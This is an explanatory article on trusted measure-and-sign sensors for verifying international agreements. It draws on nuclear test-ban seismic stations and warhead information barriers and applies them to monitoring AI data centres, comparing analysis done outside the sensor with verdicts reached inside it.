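# Trusted sensors that only measure and sign, with the analysis done outside them

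## The sensor, the analysis and who has to trust each

A measure-and-sign sensor is a monitoring device designed only to measure something at a site, digitally sign the measurements and pass them on. Software outside the device determines whether the measurements show a breach of an agreement, and both sides can read and run that software themselves. The idea developed in nuclear arms control, where rival states need instruments that both of them trust. Researchers are now adapting it to the data centres used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

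Two parties share such a device, called the sensor module. It sits on the premises of the monitored party, the state or company whose activity is under examination. The verifying party is the state or body that wants evidence of compliance.

The verifying party fears forged data, such as low readings from a meter that produces them on command, or last week's readings sent in place of today's. The monitored party fears a leak, because a device that a rival helped to build may send more out of the building than the agreed measurement. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, call the checks against these two risks authentication and certification. Authentication is the verifying party's check that the equipment and its data are genuine, and certification is the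 monitored party's check that the equipment protects that party's secrets. According to Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, authentication requires that the hardware and software report accurately and that the readings come from the right instrument, within the right time window, and have not been altered since. A signature helps authenticate the data, but it cannot show that the meter was accurate.

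Either check is fairly easy alone, as MacArthur and colleagues note, but it is harder for both parties to succeed with the same device. Once a party has finished its inspection, it wants nobody else to touch the device, so each wants to be the last to have it. Their solution is to design the device jointly and build several copies. The monitored party certifies all of them, and the verifying party then picks one at random to use on site and another to take home and dismantle. As long as the copies stay identical, whatever the verifying party finds in the dismantled one also holds for the one in use. Guarding the copies is laborious, and either party can still veto a design.

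### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose two states agree that no server rack may draw more than 100 kW for more than 72 hours in a row. A meter on a rack takes one 8-byte power reading per second, which makes 86,400 readings, or about 0.7 MB, a day. Six steps lead from the electricity in the cable to a verdict such as "within the limit", and a hidden flaw in any of them can do damage.

| Step | In the rack meter | Flaw that lets the monitored party cheat | Flaw that harms the monitored party |
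|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A sensor on the supply cable produces a small voltage in proportion to the power | The sensor reads low at high loads | The sensor also picks up fast fluctuations that betray what the computers are doing |
| Digitise | A converter turns the voltage into a number each second | The converter never goes above 99 kW | The converter samples thousands of times a second and stores the surplus |
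| Hash or sign | A processor seals the readings against later change | The secret key leaks, and the monitored party signs invented readings | Stolen data hide in the random-looking digits of a signature |
| Send | A cable carries the result out | The module skips a bad day or repeats a good one | The timing of messages spells out secrets, or an incoming message sets off sabotage |
| Classify | Software marks each second as above or below 100 kW | The marks flip after a secret trigger | The marks carry more detail than the parties agreed |
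| Judge | Software counts the seconds and applies the 72-hour rule | The answer is always "within the limit" | A false alarm accuses a party that kept the rule |

If the sensor reads low, even a faultless analysis starts from false numbers, and no software can recover the true ones. A mistake in classifying or judging is less serious as long as someone still has the raw measurements, because both parties can then correct the program and run it on them again.

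The trusted base is all the hardware and software that must work as claimed for the conclusion to hold. In every design, it includes the parts that take, digitise and seal the readings. Designs differ in whether it also includes the parts that classify and judge them.

### Why hidden circuits favour a device that does little

Two governments can reasonably worry that a chip maker planted a back door in hardware they both mean to trust, though few people worry about this in ordinary computer security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many firms in the AI chip supply chain, any of which could introduce a vulnerability into that hardware.

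Such a flaw can be tiny. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on software for hardware-security checks, uses as its test case an encryption component with an extra circuit inside. When the circuit receives three particular bytes in a row, it leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Those three bytes would turn up by chance about once in 16.8 million tries. An eight-byte trigger would turn up about once in 18 billion billion, so no programme of functional tests can be relied on to find it. If the circuit were in a power meter, the monitored party could set off the trigger without access to the device, because it controls the rack and can make the power rise and fall in the agreed pattern.

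If tests cannot exclude a hidden switch, someone has to examine the circuit itself, and the labour grows with the size of the circuit. Kütt and Glaser (2019) therefore built the warhead-inspection device in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed that chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Current processors have billions of transistors and, unlike the 6502, were all designed after people had thought of using a processor to cheat an inspector.

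In a 2026 survey of chip verification, cited by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey covers attacks that no software update can remove once the device is in service, including malicious circuit blocks bought from third parties and the substitution of one chip for another inside the package. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that sensors in AI data centres could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. They recommend designs that are "as simple as possible", open to both sides and perhaps jointly developed, with physical limits on what the device can send. They also expect full scanning and disclosure to be harder for chips that analyse data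 on site than for devices that only collect it.

The main reason for taking functions out of the module is to reduce the circuitry in which a switch could be hidden, but the number of functions is only a rough guide to the amount of circuitry. A meter that only measures and signs, but runs on a modern processor under a full operating system, has as many places to hide a switch as one that also analyses its measurements.

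### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one reading gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A day of readings from the rack takes up 691,200 bytes, and its 32-byte hash will in practice match no other file.

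The monitored party can therefore hand over the hash today and the file next year, and the verifying party can check that the file has not changed since. The hash serves as a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing them. A hash of a single power reading would not hide it, however, because the reading has perhaps a hundred thousand plausible values, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. So the module mixes a secret random number into the data before hashing, and the monitored party discloses that number when it hands over the file.

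Commitments also let two parties who don't trust each other toss a coin. In the scheme that Cankaya and colleagues use, each side's device picks a number and sends a commitment to it. Both sides reveal their numbers only after both commitments are sent, and the two numbers are combined to give the result. Neither side can pick its number after seeing the other's, so neither can influence the outcome.

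A hash does not show who computed it, so the module has to sign it. The module computes the signature, another number, from the hash and a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. But a signing key breaks one of the design rules that MacArthur and colleagues set for both parties, "no secret keys", which they list next to the rule against black boxes. Anyone who copies the key can forge the record. A plain hash needs no key, but then something else, such as a cable that both sides can watch, has to establish that the hash came from the meter.

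### What goes into the meter

If the meter only signs, its program is roughly this:

```
every second:
    p = read_power()
    add p to today's file
at midnight:
    h = hash(meter number, date, today's file)
    send today's file and sign(h)
```

If the meter also does the analysis, its program needs a running count, and the meter sends a signed verdict instead of the file. The 72-hour limit is 259,200 seconds.

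```
every second:
    if p > 100 kW:   run = run + 1
    otherwise:       run = 0
    if run > 259200: verdict = "over the limit"
```

The addition is three lines, far fewer than the signing code, so moving a rule this simple out of the meter hardly shortens the inspection. The move mostly takes out of the meter a set of decisions that the three lines conceal. One second at 99 kW resets the count to zero, so an operator could run at 140 kW for months by dipping briefly every third day, which the parties may or may not have meant to forbid. They also have to decide how to treat a missing reading and whether the count survives a power cut. If the analysis is inside the meter, each change to these decisions requires new code in a sealed box and another round of certification and authentication. If it is outside, the parties can edit a program on an ordinary computer and run it on the signed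 readings they already have.

The code would also grow quickly if the rule were harder to check. A threshold on one number can't express "no training of large AI models". To recognise training from a power trace, the module would need a classifier, which would give both sides far more code to examine and argue about.

Sending the whole file of per-second power readings may reveal when the rack was busy and something about what it was doing. A monitored party that considers this secret will not accept the meter, however simple it is.

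### Four places for the verdict

The verdict on the rack can come about in any of four places.

- **With the verifying party.** The module sends the signed readings, and the verifying party applies the rule in software that the monitored party can read and run too. The seismic stations that listen for nuclear tests work on this principle.
- **Inside the module.** Only the answer leaves the site. Arms-control engineers call such a device an information barrier when it measures warheads. For AI chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" placed beside the chip to do the checking there.
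- **In a proof that the monitored party makes.** The readings stay at home, and the monitored party's own computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agreed computation on the hidden record gave the answer "within the limit", reveals nothing else about the record and, if the method is sound, has only a negligible chance of passing when the statement is false.
- **In an evaluation of samples that both parties watch.** The module sends only hashes. Later the verifying party picks some of them, the monitored party produces the matching data, and a computer that both sides guard carries out the check without showing the data to the verifying party.

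Proposals for AI data centres often combine several of these. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlines one scheme that puts narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and runs the confidential analysis in a separate, mutually verified data centre.

### No AI agreement yet requires such a device

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement known to be in force requires anyone to install a trusted sensor, whether it only measures and signs or also does the analysis. The United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, and neither mentions monitoring equipment. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply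 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

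In the United States, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have promised the White House that they will have an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. The companies also promised a timetable for technical controls on their models, but these would be the companies' own controls, and no rival state would be relying on them.

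Treaties that would need such hardware exist as drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of AI training runs. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The equipment is less advanced than the drafts. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, were still asking in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* for more research and testing before anyone could settle on an arrangement acceptable to both countries.

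## The case for a module that only measures and signs

This kind of module has had its longest trial in nuclear-test monitoring. Seismologists can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but a small one is harder to pick out, especially in a cavity that muffles the shock. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) puts the required station spacing at 100 to 1,000 km, so monitoring a country the size of the Soviet Union requires stations on its own soil. Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working out how both sides could trust such a station, and Gustavus Simmons, who worked there, explained the reasoning in a series of papers.

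### A seismic station on the other side's soil

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes an accurate station already exists. A cheat can therefore only interfere with its data, by forging readings, altering them or resending old ones. The monitored party, which Simmons calls the host, has the opportunity to do this because the station sends its messages from the host's territory.

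Encryption can stop forgery and alteration. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the station takes a 48-bit message, adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits as one block with a secret key. The verifying party decrypts the block and looks for the zeros. Without the key, the monitored party can only guess, and a made-up block has one chance in 65,536 of ending in 16 zeros after decryption. A genuine old block would still pass if the monitored party resent it, so each message also needs something that changes every time, such as a time stamp.

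But the monitored party can't read the encrypted data leaving its country. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) explains that it may suspect the foreign seismometer of sending out spying data along with the seismic readings. So it insists on reading whatever the station sends. With a single secret key, anyone who can decrypt a block can also encrypt a false one, so the verifying party can hand over the key only after the message has arrived. Until then, Simmons notes, the monitored party has to take the contents on trust, and it may not accept that risk if the message is very long.

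Sandia fielded its National Seismic Station in under 18 months in the late 1970s. The station sent its readings unencrypted, so the monitored party could read them without waiting. Each one-second block carried an authentication word, a number computed from the block and a secret key word. The authentication circuits sat in the borehole near the seismometers, inside a radiation shield that kept anyone from probing for the key words. The assembly destroyed the key words if anyone tried to raise it.

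That is good enough for a verifying party that only has to convince itself. But suppose the station records a test and the verifying party takes the record to the United Nations. The verifying party must hold the key words to check the authentication words, so it could have invented the readings. The monitored party will point this out, and a neutral state has no way to tell whether the readings are real. Giving the neutral state the key words doesn't help, because it could then forge readings too.

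With public-key signatures, the key that checks a message cannot sign one, so only the module in the borehole needs the signing key. The monitored party can read and check each message before letting it out of the country, although Simmons showed that the signature itself can carry hidden information. The verifying party knows that the monitored party could not have produced the signature, and a neutral state can check it without relying on either of them. In Omura's account, the module signs each block of seismic data and sends it to both superpowers and perhaps to the United Nations.

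If the verifying party built the module, it may have kept a copy of the signing key, and then it could forge records just as it could with a shared key. In 1988 Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication channels together, so that each participant needs to trust only the part it supplied. A station might contain one signing unit from the monitored party, one from the verifying party and one from a neutral state, and a block would count as genuine only with all three signatures. Nobody could then forge a record undetected unless all the parties colluded, and no party could discredit a record on its own. If the monitored party published its signing key after an incriminating measurement to make it look forged, the other two signatures would still authenticate it. No participant has to keep any of the data secret from another.

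### How the test-ban network divides the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network has been running provisionally for years. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) gives the planned total as 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, or sample the air for radioactive traces.

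In May 1996, shortly before the treaty opened for signature, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* compared the options for Sandia, from authenticating data at various points in the network to not authenticating it at all. It recommended public-key methods for any monitoring with many member states, and authentication at every critical station. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also called for signatures on the commands sent to stations, tamper protection for the sensors and a short-term archive on site.

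A seismic station in the network performs only a few tasks. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe three basic parts: a seismometer, a recorder that digitises and timestamps the ground motion, and a link to the outside. The recorder takes at least 40 samples a second and packs them into frames of ten seconds or less. A small security device, called a token, then signs each frame. In the make of equipment covered by Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, the token signs a hash of the data and keeps the secret key in its own hardware. Each frame has to reach the International Data Centre in Vienna within five minutes, and the station or a national centre keeps at least seven days of data in case the connection fails.

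The signature protects the data only from the token onwards. Anyone who could reach the wiring between the seismometer and the token could feed in a false signal, and the token would sign it. The equipment therefore sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the seismic data stream shows whether anyone has opened the enclosure. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a further check that needs no cryptography. Analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

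The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and searches for events only in data that pass. Its software looks for signals, groups those from the same source and works out where and when the event happened. It then screens out events that look natural. The centre can drop any event that it confidently places below 10 km, because nobody is going to set off a bomb that deep. Another screen compares two kinds of seismic wave. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong short-period waves through the body of the Earth, the earthquake produces stronger long-period waves along the surface. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* (Richards, 2000) reports a preliminary study in which this comparison screened out about 80% of shallow events and none of the nuclear explosions.

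Member states, not the centre, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the centre's bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Member states have equal access to all the data, raw or processed. A state can also give the centre its own screening criteria, which the centre will apply free of charge, treating the output as that state's product. The network's planners could have given the centre a larger role. Before the treaty was concluded, the US National Academies noted that nobody had yet settled how far the centre should go in identifying events. Coxhead and Jepsen point out that, under other treaties, the bodies that inspect civil nuclear plants and chemical weapons assess the evidence themselves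 and report to states on compliance.

Richards explains that the decision to call an event a possible nuclear explosion is left to states because it may mean asking for an inspection on another state's territory, which takes political as well as technical judgement. But at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve an on-site inspection, so a suspected state with enough allies could block one however clear the signals were. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states formally entitled to demand a challenge inspection don't do so when a great power backs the violator. For AI, they propose inspections triggered automatically by anomalies in computing activity. Such a trigger is itself a limited verdict, although software outside the module could compute it from signed readings.

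### Fewer functions to inspect

The software that finds, locates and screens events runs outside the stations, so nobody has to examine it there. That is a far larger saving than the three lines of code in the rack meter. Seismic analysis takes a great deal of software and human review, and if the software were sealed in every borehole, both sides would have many places to look for a hidden switch.

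Even with the analysis done elsewhere, a station still takes months to inspect. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations* (Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, 2000) describes the tests that Sandia ran on American stations before the international inspectors arrived. The engineers compared the seismometers with a calibrated one, fed the digitiser a standard voltage, checked the clock and reviewed the security of the software. They also cut the power to see whether the station recovered. Some stations then had to run for at least three months before they could qualify. Signing, one of the module's only two jobs, caused trouble before the network was complete. Authentication had been "problematic" at monitoring stations, partly because manufacturers did not have detailed specifications to build to.

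A module that only measures and signs doesn't need upgrading when the analysis changes, but its cryptography still becomes outdated. The network adopted a signature standard in 1999. Cryptographers later found weaknesses in its hash function, and its 1,024-bit keys became uncomfortably short. In 2017 the supplier announced that it would stop making the preferred token. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, 2019) describes new software and firmware for a stronger kind of signature, and support for a replacement card that cost €56, where the old one had cost more than €1,000.

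### New rules for old records

According to one theory in the 1980s, explosions keep more of their strength at high frequencies than earthquakes do, so even a small nuclear test should stand out clearly in that range. Sandia National Laboratories checked this with a seismometer at Nelson, Nevada, by comparing a nuclear explosion with an earthquake of about the same magnitude. Both were about 180 km from the seismometer and only some 20 km apart, so their waves travelled almost the same path. Above 20 cycles a second, only the earthquake's signal rose above the background noise, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

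If engineers had built the theory into sealed stations, the stations would have been biased towards earthquakes over explosions, and someone would have had to reopen every borehole to correct them. By 2000 seismologists had a better high-frequency test, which compares different types of wave from the same event. According to Richards, it works down to magnitude 3 and perhaps lower. Researchers tried it on data that a prototype of the Vienna centre had collected, and it screened out more than 60% of events of magnitude 3.5 or above. They could run the test because the centre had the ground motion itself, rather than only old verdicts such as "earthquake" or "explosion".

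The case for a module that only measures and signs is strong, and it would carry over to AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical-weapons procedures of 1997 still largely apply, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspection rules for AI would therefore need continual revision. If the rules are kept outside the module, the parties can revise them without replacing it, just as electricity suppliers can change tariffs without replacing meters.

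However, a raw record can't be used to answer every later question. The minimum rate for the test-ban stations, 40 samples a second, captures nothing above 20 cycles a second, so the 1980s proposal, which covered frequencies up to 40, would have needed faster digitisers. Parties that want to be able to answer new questions later have to record more finely than today's rule requires. The monitored party may object to that, and to later analysis in general, because a method invented after it hands over the record may extract more information than it agreed to give.

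Keeping the analysis outside the sensor also eases a conflict that Richards identifies in test-ban monitoring. Simple methods are robust and objective, and diplomats can follow them. More sophisticated methods detect more, but they depend on expert judgement and change from year to year. A sealed station that did its own analysis would force the parties to choose between them. If the station only measures and signs, the data centre can publish a simple, stable screen while each state runs the most advanced analysis it can on the same data.

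### Tracing a disagreement to one step

If both sides run the same program on the same signed record, they get the same answer. The record is more useful when their answers differ, because they can then find out where the difference began.

In the rack meter example, the load may not stay above 100 kW for more than 72 hours in a row. The load goes above 100 kW at 06:00 on Monday and stays there until 18:00 on Thursday, a total of 84 hours. At 06:00 on Wednesday the meter restarts and misses 40 readings. The parties hadn't thought of missing readings when they agreed on the program, so each has since added a line to handle them. Each side now runs its own version on the same four daily files and prints the result of every step.

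| Step | Monitored party's run | Verifying party's run |
|---|---|---|
| Check the four signatures | Valid | Valid |
| Hash the files | Same four hashes | Same four hashes |
| Count the readings | 345,560 | 345,560 |
| Count the seconds above 100 kW | 302,360 | 302,360 |
| Find the longest run | 172,800 seconds | 302,360 seconds |
| Compare with 259,200 seconds | "Within the limit" | "Over the limit" |

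The runs agree until the fifth step, so the readings and the classification are not in dispute. The two sides can put the lines that find the longest run next to each other:

```
monitored party:   if a reading is missing:  run = 0
verifying party:   if a reading is missing:  leave run as it is
```

The monitored party's version of the program ends a run of exactly 48 hours at Wednesday's gap and restarts the count, while the verifying party's version continues counting after the gap. The apparent accusation of cheating is therefore a dispute about the wording of the agreement, which lawyers can settle without opening the meter. Both sides then adopt the same line of code and rerun the program on the files they already have.

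If the meter had done the analysis itself, it would have contained one of these two lines and output only the verdict. With the monitored party's line, the verifying party would have received a signed "within the limit" and never learned that the rack had run above 100 kW for three and a half days. With the other line, the monitored party would have faced an accusation and had no record to show that it was about a 40-second gap.

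The comparison cannot detect a sensor that reads too low, because every row of the table would still match. The files also cannot show whether the meter restarted by accident or because someone pulled a plug.

### Why states accept this for earthquakes

States share raw seismic data because the data reveal little that they want to hide. In the original problem, the monitored party feared that the station would send something besides ground motion, and being able to read every message removed most of that fear. The ground motion itself was hardly secret. Hundreds of institutions run seismometers, and in 2000 Richards could already list large parts of the world where earthquake researchers recorded events down to magnitude 3 or lower and made their data freely available. The approach depends on the readings revealing little. If the readings themselves are secret, as they may be for the rack,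 being able to read them before they leave does not reassure the monitored party.

Physics also helped, because seismic waves cross borders and several stations, usually in different countries, pick up most events that matter for the treaty. To hide a test, a state would have to falsify its own stations' data to match records it does not control. Coxhead and Jepsen expect disputes to be about what an event was, and hardly ever about whether it happened. The network can also tolerate gaps. It requires at least 98% of the data from a seismic station, so nearly half an hour a day may be missing, but other stations will usually cover the loss. By contrast, no other cable in a data centre carries the same signal as the power cable being measured. A second meter on the building's supply would show only the total for all the racks, and losing 40 seconds of data from one rack can change the verdict.

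The treaty also bans a single activity, which usually has large physical effects. If the signals are ambiguous, inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for cracks, aftershocks and radioactive gas. Rules on AI may not have such a clear target. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can train medical models as well as cyberweapons. An inspector of the cluster has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, a much vaguer question than whether a bomb went off.

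The burdens and benefits were roughly equal, too. As Omura describes it, the Soviet Union would have had seismometers in the United States, just as the United States had them in the Soviet Union. Under the treaty, a state that hosts a station gets everyone else's data in return, but must let the treaty organisation in to check the equipment. Shared data are worth less to a state without seismologists, which will probably rely on the bulletins from Vienna. For that state, the data centre comes close to being the judge after all. A related danger, which Draelos's second study left unresolved, is that the data centre might be a single point of failure.

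The network has performed well in practice, but the division of judgement is untried where it would matter most, when a state denies a nuclear test. The network detected North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, both quite small by historical standards, and Coxhead and Jepsen judge the centre's reports on them timely and accurate. But North Korea had announced both tests. The treaty is not yet in force, so no state has had to use the signed record to overcome another's denial before the Executive Council.

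Engineers have tried to extend the method to data that do contain secrets. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and passes them to the monitored party. That party can black out passages before forwarding the data, and the verifying party can still confirm that the rest is authentic. This works when the secret and the evidence are in different parts of the record, as when a camera watching a sealed door also records a face. But in the rack meter, the readings that reveal when the computers were busy are also the ones needed to check the 72-hour rule, so the verifying party could not check it if the monitored party blacked them out.

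## The case for a module that also reaches the verdict

Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty as the verifying party in the rack example, because they need the readings that the other side has to hide. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds a real one. The uranium or plutonium inside emits gamma rays, and a detector can count the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum. Kütt and Glaser explain that the spectrum depends on the isotopes in the object, their mass and their geometry. The spectrum is good evidence that the object is a warhead, but it also reveals part of the design, which every nuclear-weapon state guards closely.

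In *Trusted Processor*, a joint paper from a Russian nuclear-weapons institute and Sandia, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) propose running the whole analysis automatically inside the device and releasing only one bit, yes or no. The inspector gets an answer based on the complete measurement, and the monitored party reveals only what it agreed to reveal. Engineers had first thought of putting a filter between the detector and the analysis, but the paper explains that a filter leaks secrets if it lets a lot through and makes the result unreliable if it removes a lot. On this view, a signed raw record of a warhead is no use, because it can never leave the site.

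The device can reach a yes-or-no answer in two ways. In the attribute approach, it checks the object for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object with a reference warhead, which the inspector might choose at random from those mounted on missiles.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States outlined one of the earliest designs, CIVET, in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988). *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes the prototype, which had a single custom-built processor board and no operating system. The verifying party supplied a memory card with a check code for every word of the agreed program, and the board stopped if a word did not match its code. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier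 system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, American officials tried CIVET on warheads and warhead components in several exercises.

### How TRIS arrives at its answer

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, uses templates. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001), Seager, Mitchell and colleagues put the protection of secrets first, and therefore concluded that the monitored party must supply the equipment. A welded steel canister contains two identical small computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret measurements, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the red computer has secret data, the two can exchange only whole numbers, each standing for a fixed command or message.

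An inspection goes roughly like this:

1. The inspector scans the canister with an electromagnetic probe. The random crystal pattern in the welds identifies the canister, and the scan also shows up holes that are invisible to the eye.
2. The inspector types in a number. Each computer hashes its own program together with that number and displays the result, which should match the result from an identical unit with the correct program.
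3. Each party supplies a random number. The red computer combines them into a signing key, which neither party can work out from its own number alone and which disappears when the power goes off.
4. The red computer measures the background radiation and calibrates the detector against thorium, which emits gamma rays at known energies.
5. It measures the reference warhead, subtracts the background and reduces the spectrum to 17 numbers, one for each band of energies. It signs these numbers, with their uncertainties, as the template.
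6. When an item comes up for inspection, the red computer checks the signature on the template, measures the item and compares the two spectra.
7. It sends the black computer a number, and the display shows the message for "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

The comparison in the sixth step is a standard statistical test called reduced chi-square. In essence, it is an average over the 17 bands:

```
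score = average of (item − template)² / variance
```

The variance covers random variation in the counts and the normal differences between warheads of the same type. An item that matches the template should score around 1. TRIS confirms the item if the score is below 4, so the typical difference must be less than two standard deviations.

As with the 72-hour rule, having the module reach the verdict adds little for anyone to inspect. Kütt and Glaser's 6502 device, an Apple IIe home computer, ran a similar test and detected subtle differences between radiation sources after two or three minutes of measurement. Most of the hardware in TRIS digitises the pulses, builds the spectrum and keeps it secret, and a module that only measured and signed would need nearly all of it too.

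### Trouble with the electronics

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) lists three features that made the first TRIS hard for an inspector to check. The commercial instrument that built the spectrum sat outside the protected canister. A programmable logic chip inside held data that the hash check did not cover. The canister scan was sensitive but slow, taking about 20 minutes.

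The logic chip was among the hardest to fix. The manufacturer's tools could read its contents, but the engineers would have had to authenticate those tools too, so they wrote their own routine. It sends the chip a 9-bit address, gets 304 bits back and repeats this until it has read everything. The data layout varies by address, so the routine has to treat each address separately. For the canister, the team tried a heat-imaging method that takes a few seconds. It found all but the smallest of the holes they had drilled and expertly repaired as a test.

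Even a complete hash has a weakness, because the processor under suspicion computes it. A processor with a hidden switch could keep a clean copy of the program and hash that copy while running a different program.

Kryukov and colleagues would not use the type of computer board used in TRIS because it had many layers of wiring, its packaging made the chips hard to examine, and it needed an operating system. They wanted boards with only two layers and a small program written in the processor's own instructions. They conceded that these choices could not fully rule out a "shadow processor", their term for a hidden circuit that alters the result on command. Their fallback was to shield the device so that no command could reach it.

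But the shield has to let in gamma rays from the object. The Russian specialists who examined CIVET with Vanier and colleagues gave the example of a radioactive label that triggers a false answer. The monitored party could put the label on a container of scrap and have it confirmed as a warhead. The specialists praised CIVET's simple hardware and lack of an operating system, but they had no description of some of its commercial software libraries.

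Secrecy also limits what an inspector can do afterwards. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions*, assume that no component that has recorded classified data may leave the country or be examined by the verifying party. The inspectors can therefore dismantle only an identical unit chosen at random, and they need to be sure that nobody has swapped either unit. Hauck and colleagues consulted research on stage magic and warn that a fire alarm or a medical emergency could cover a switch. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that the monitored party also has a prime chance to tamper if its own certification checks give it close access to the equipment with no inspector present.

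After almost thirty years of research, Kütt and Glaser found no system that both satisfied the monitored party on classified items and gave the inspector high confidence in the result. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues knew of only one radiation detector ever used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons (*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, 2020). It was a simple neutron counter, which confirmed that an object was *not* a nuclear weapon if the count stayed below a threshold.

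Sandia has since tried other ways of dividing the device. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the monitored party supplies the red-side hardware, the inspecting party supplies the program that runs on it, and each party has its own black side. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a device with the two sides in separate enclosures and the circuit boards turned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

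Another approach is to keep the secret out of the digital electronics. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, considered measuring the warhead together with other radioactive materials, so that the combined spectrum does not reveal the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a method that uses analogue circuits to measure selected parts of a neutron signal. The method distinguished depleted from highly enriched uranium with high confidence.

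These difficulties do not mean that warhead inspectors should have used a module that only measures and signs. That module would have held the same secret spectrum in much the same electronics, and could not have released it for outside analysis. For warheads, the argument for an internal verdict correctly describes what the monitored party will accept, but thirty years of work have not shown that the verifying party can trust the result.

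### A processor beside the AI chip

The most developed proposal of this kind for AI is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned three reports on it, the first of which is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the guarantee processor monitors every instruction and every piece of data going in or out. It can therefore count the arithmetic operations the AI chip performs without counting any twice. If a rule limited the size of training runs, the processor could compare the count with the limit and release only the result of that comparison.

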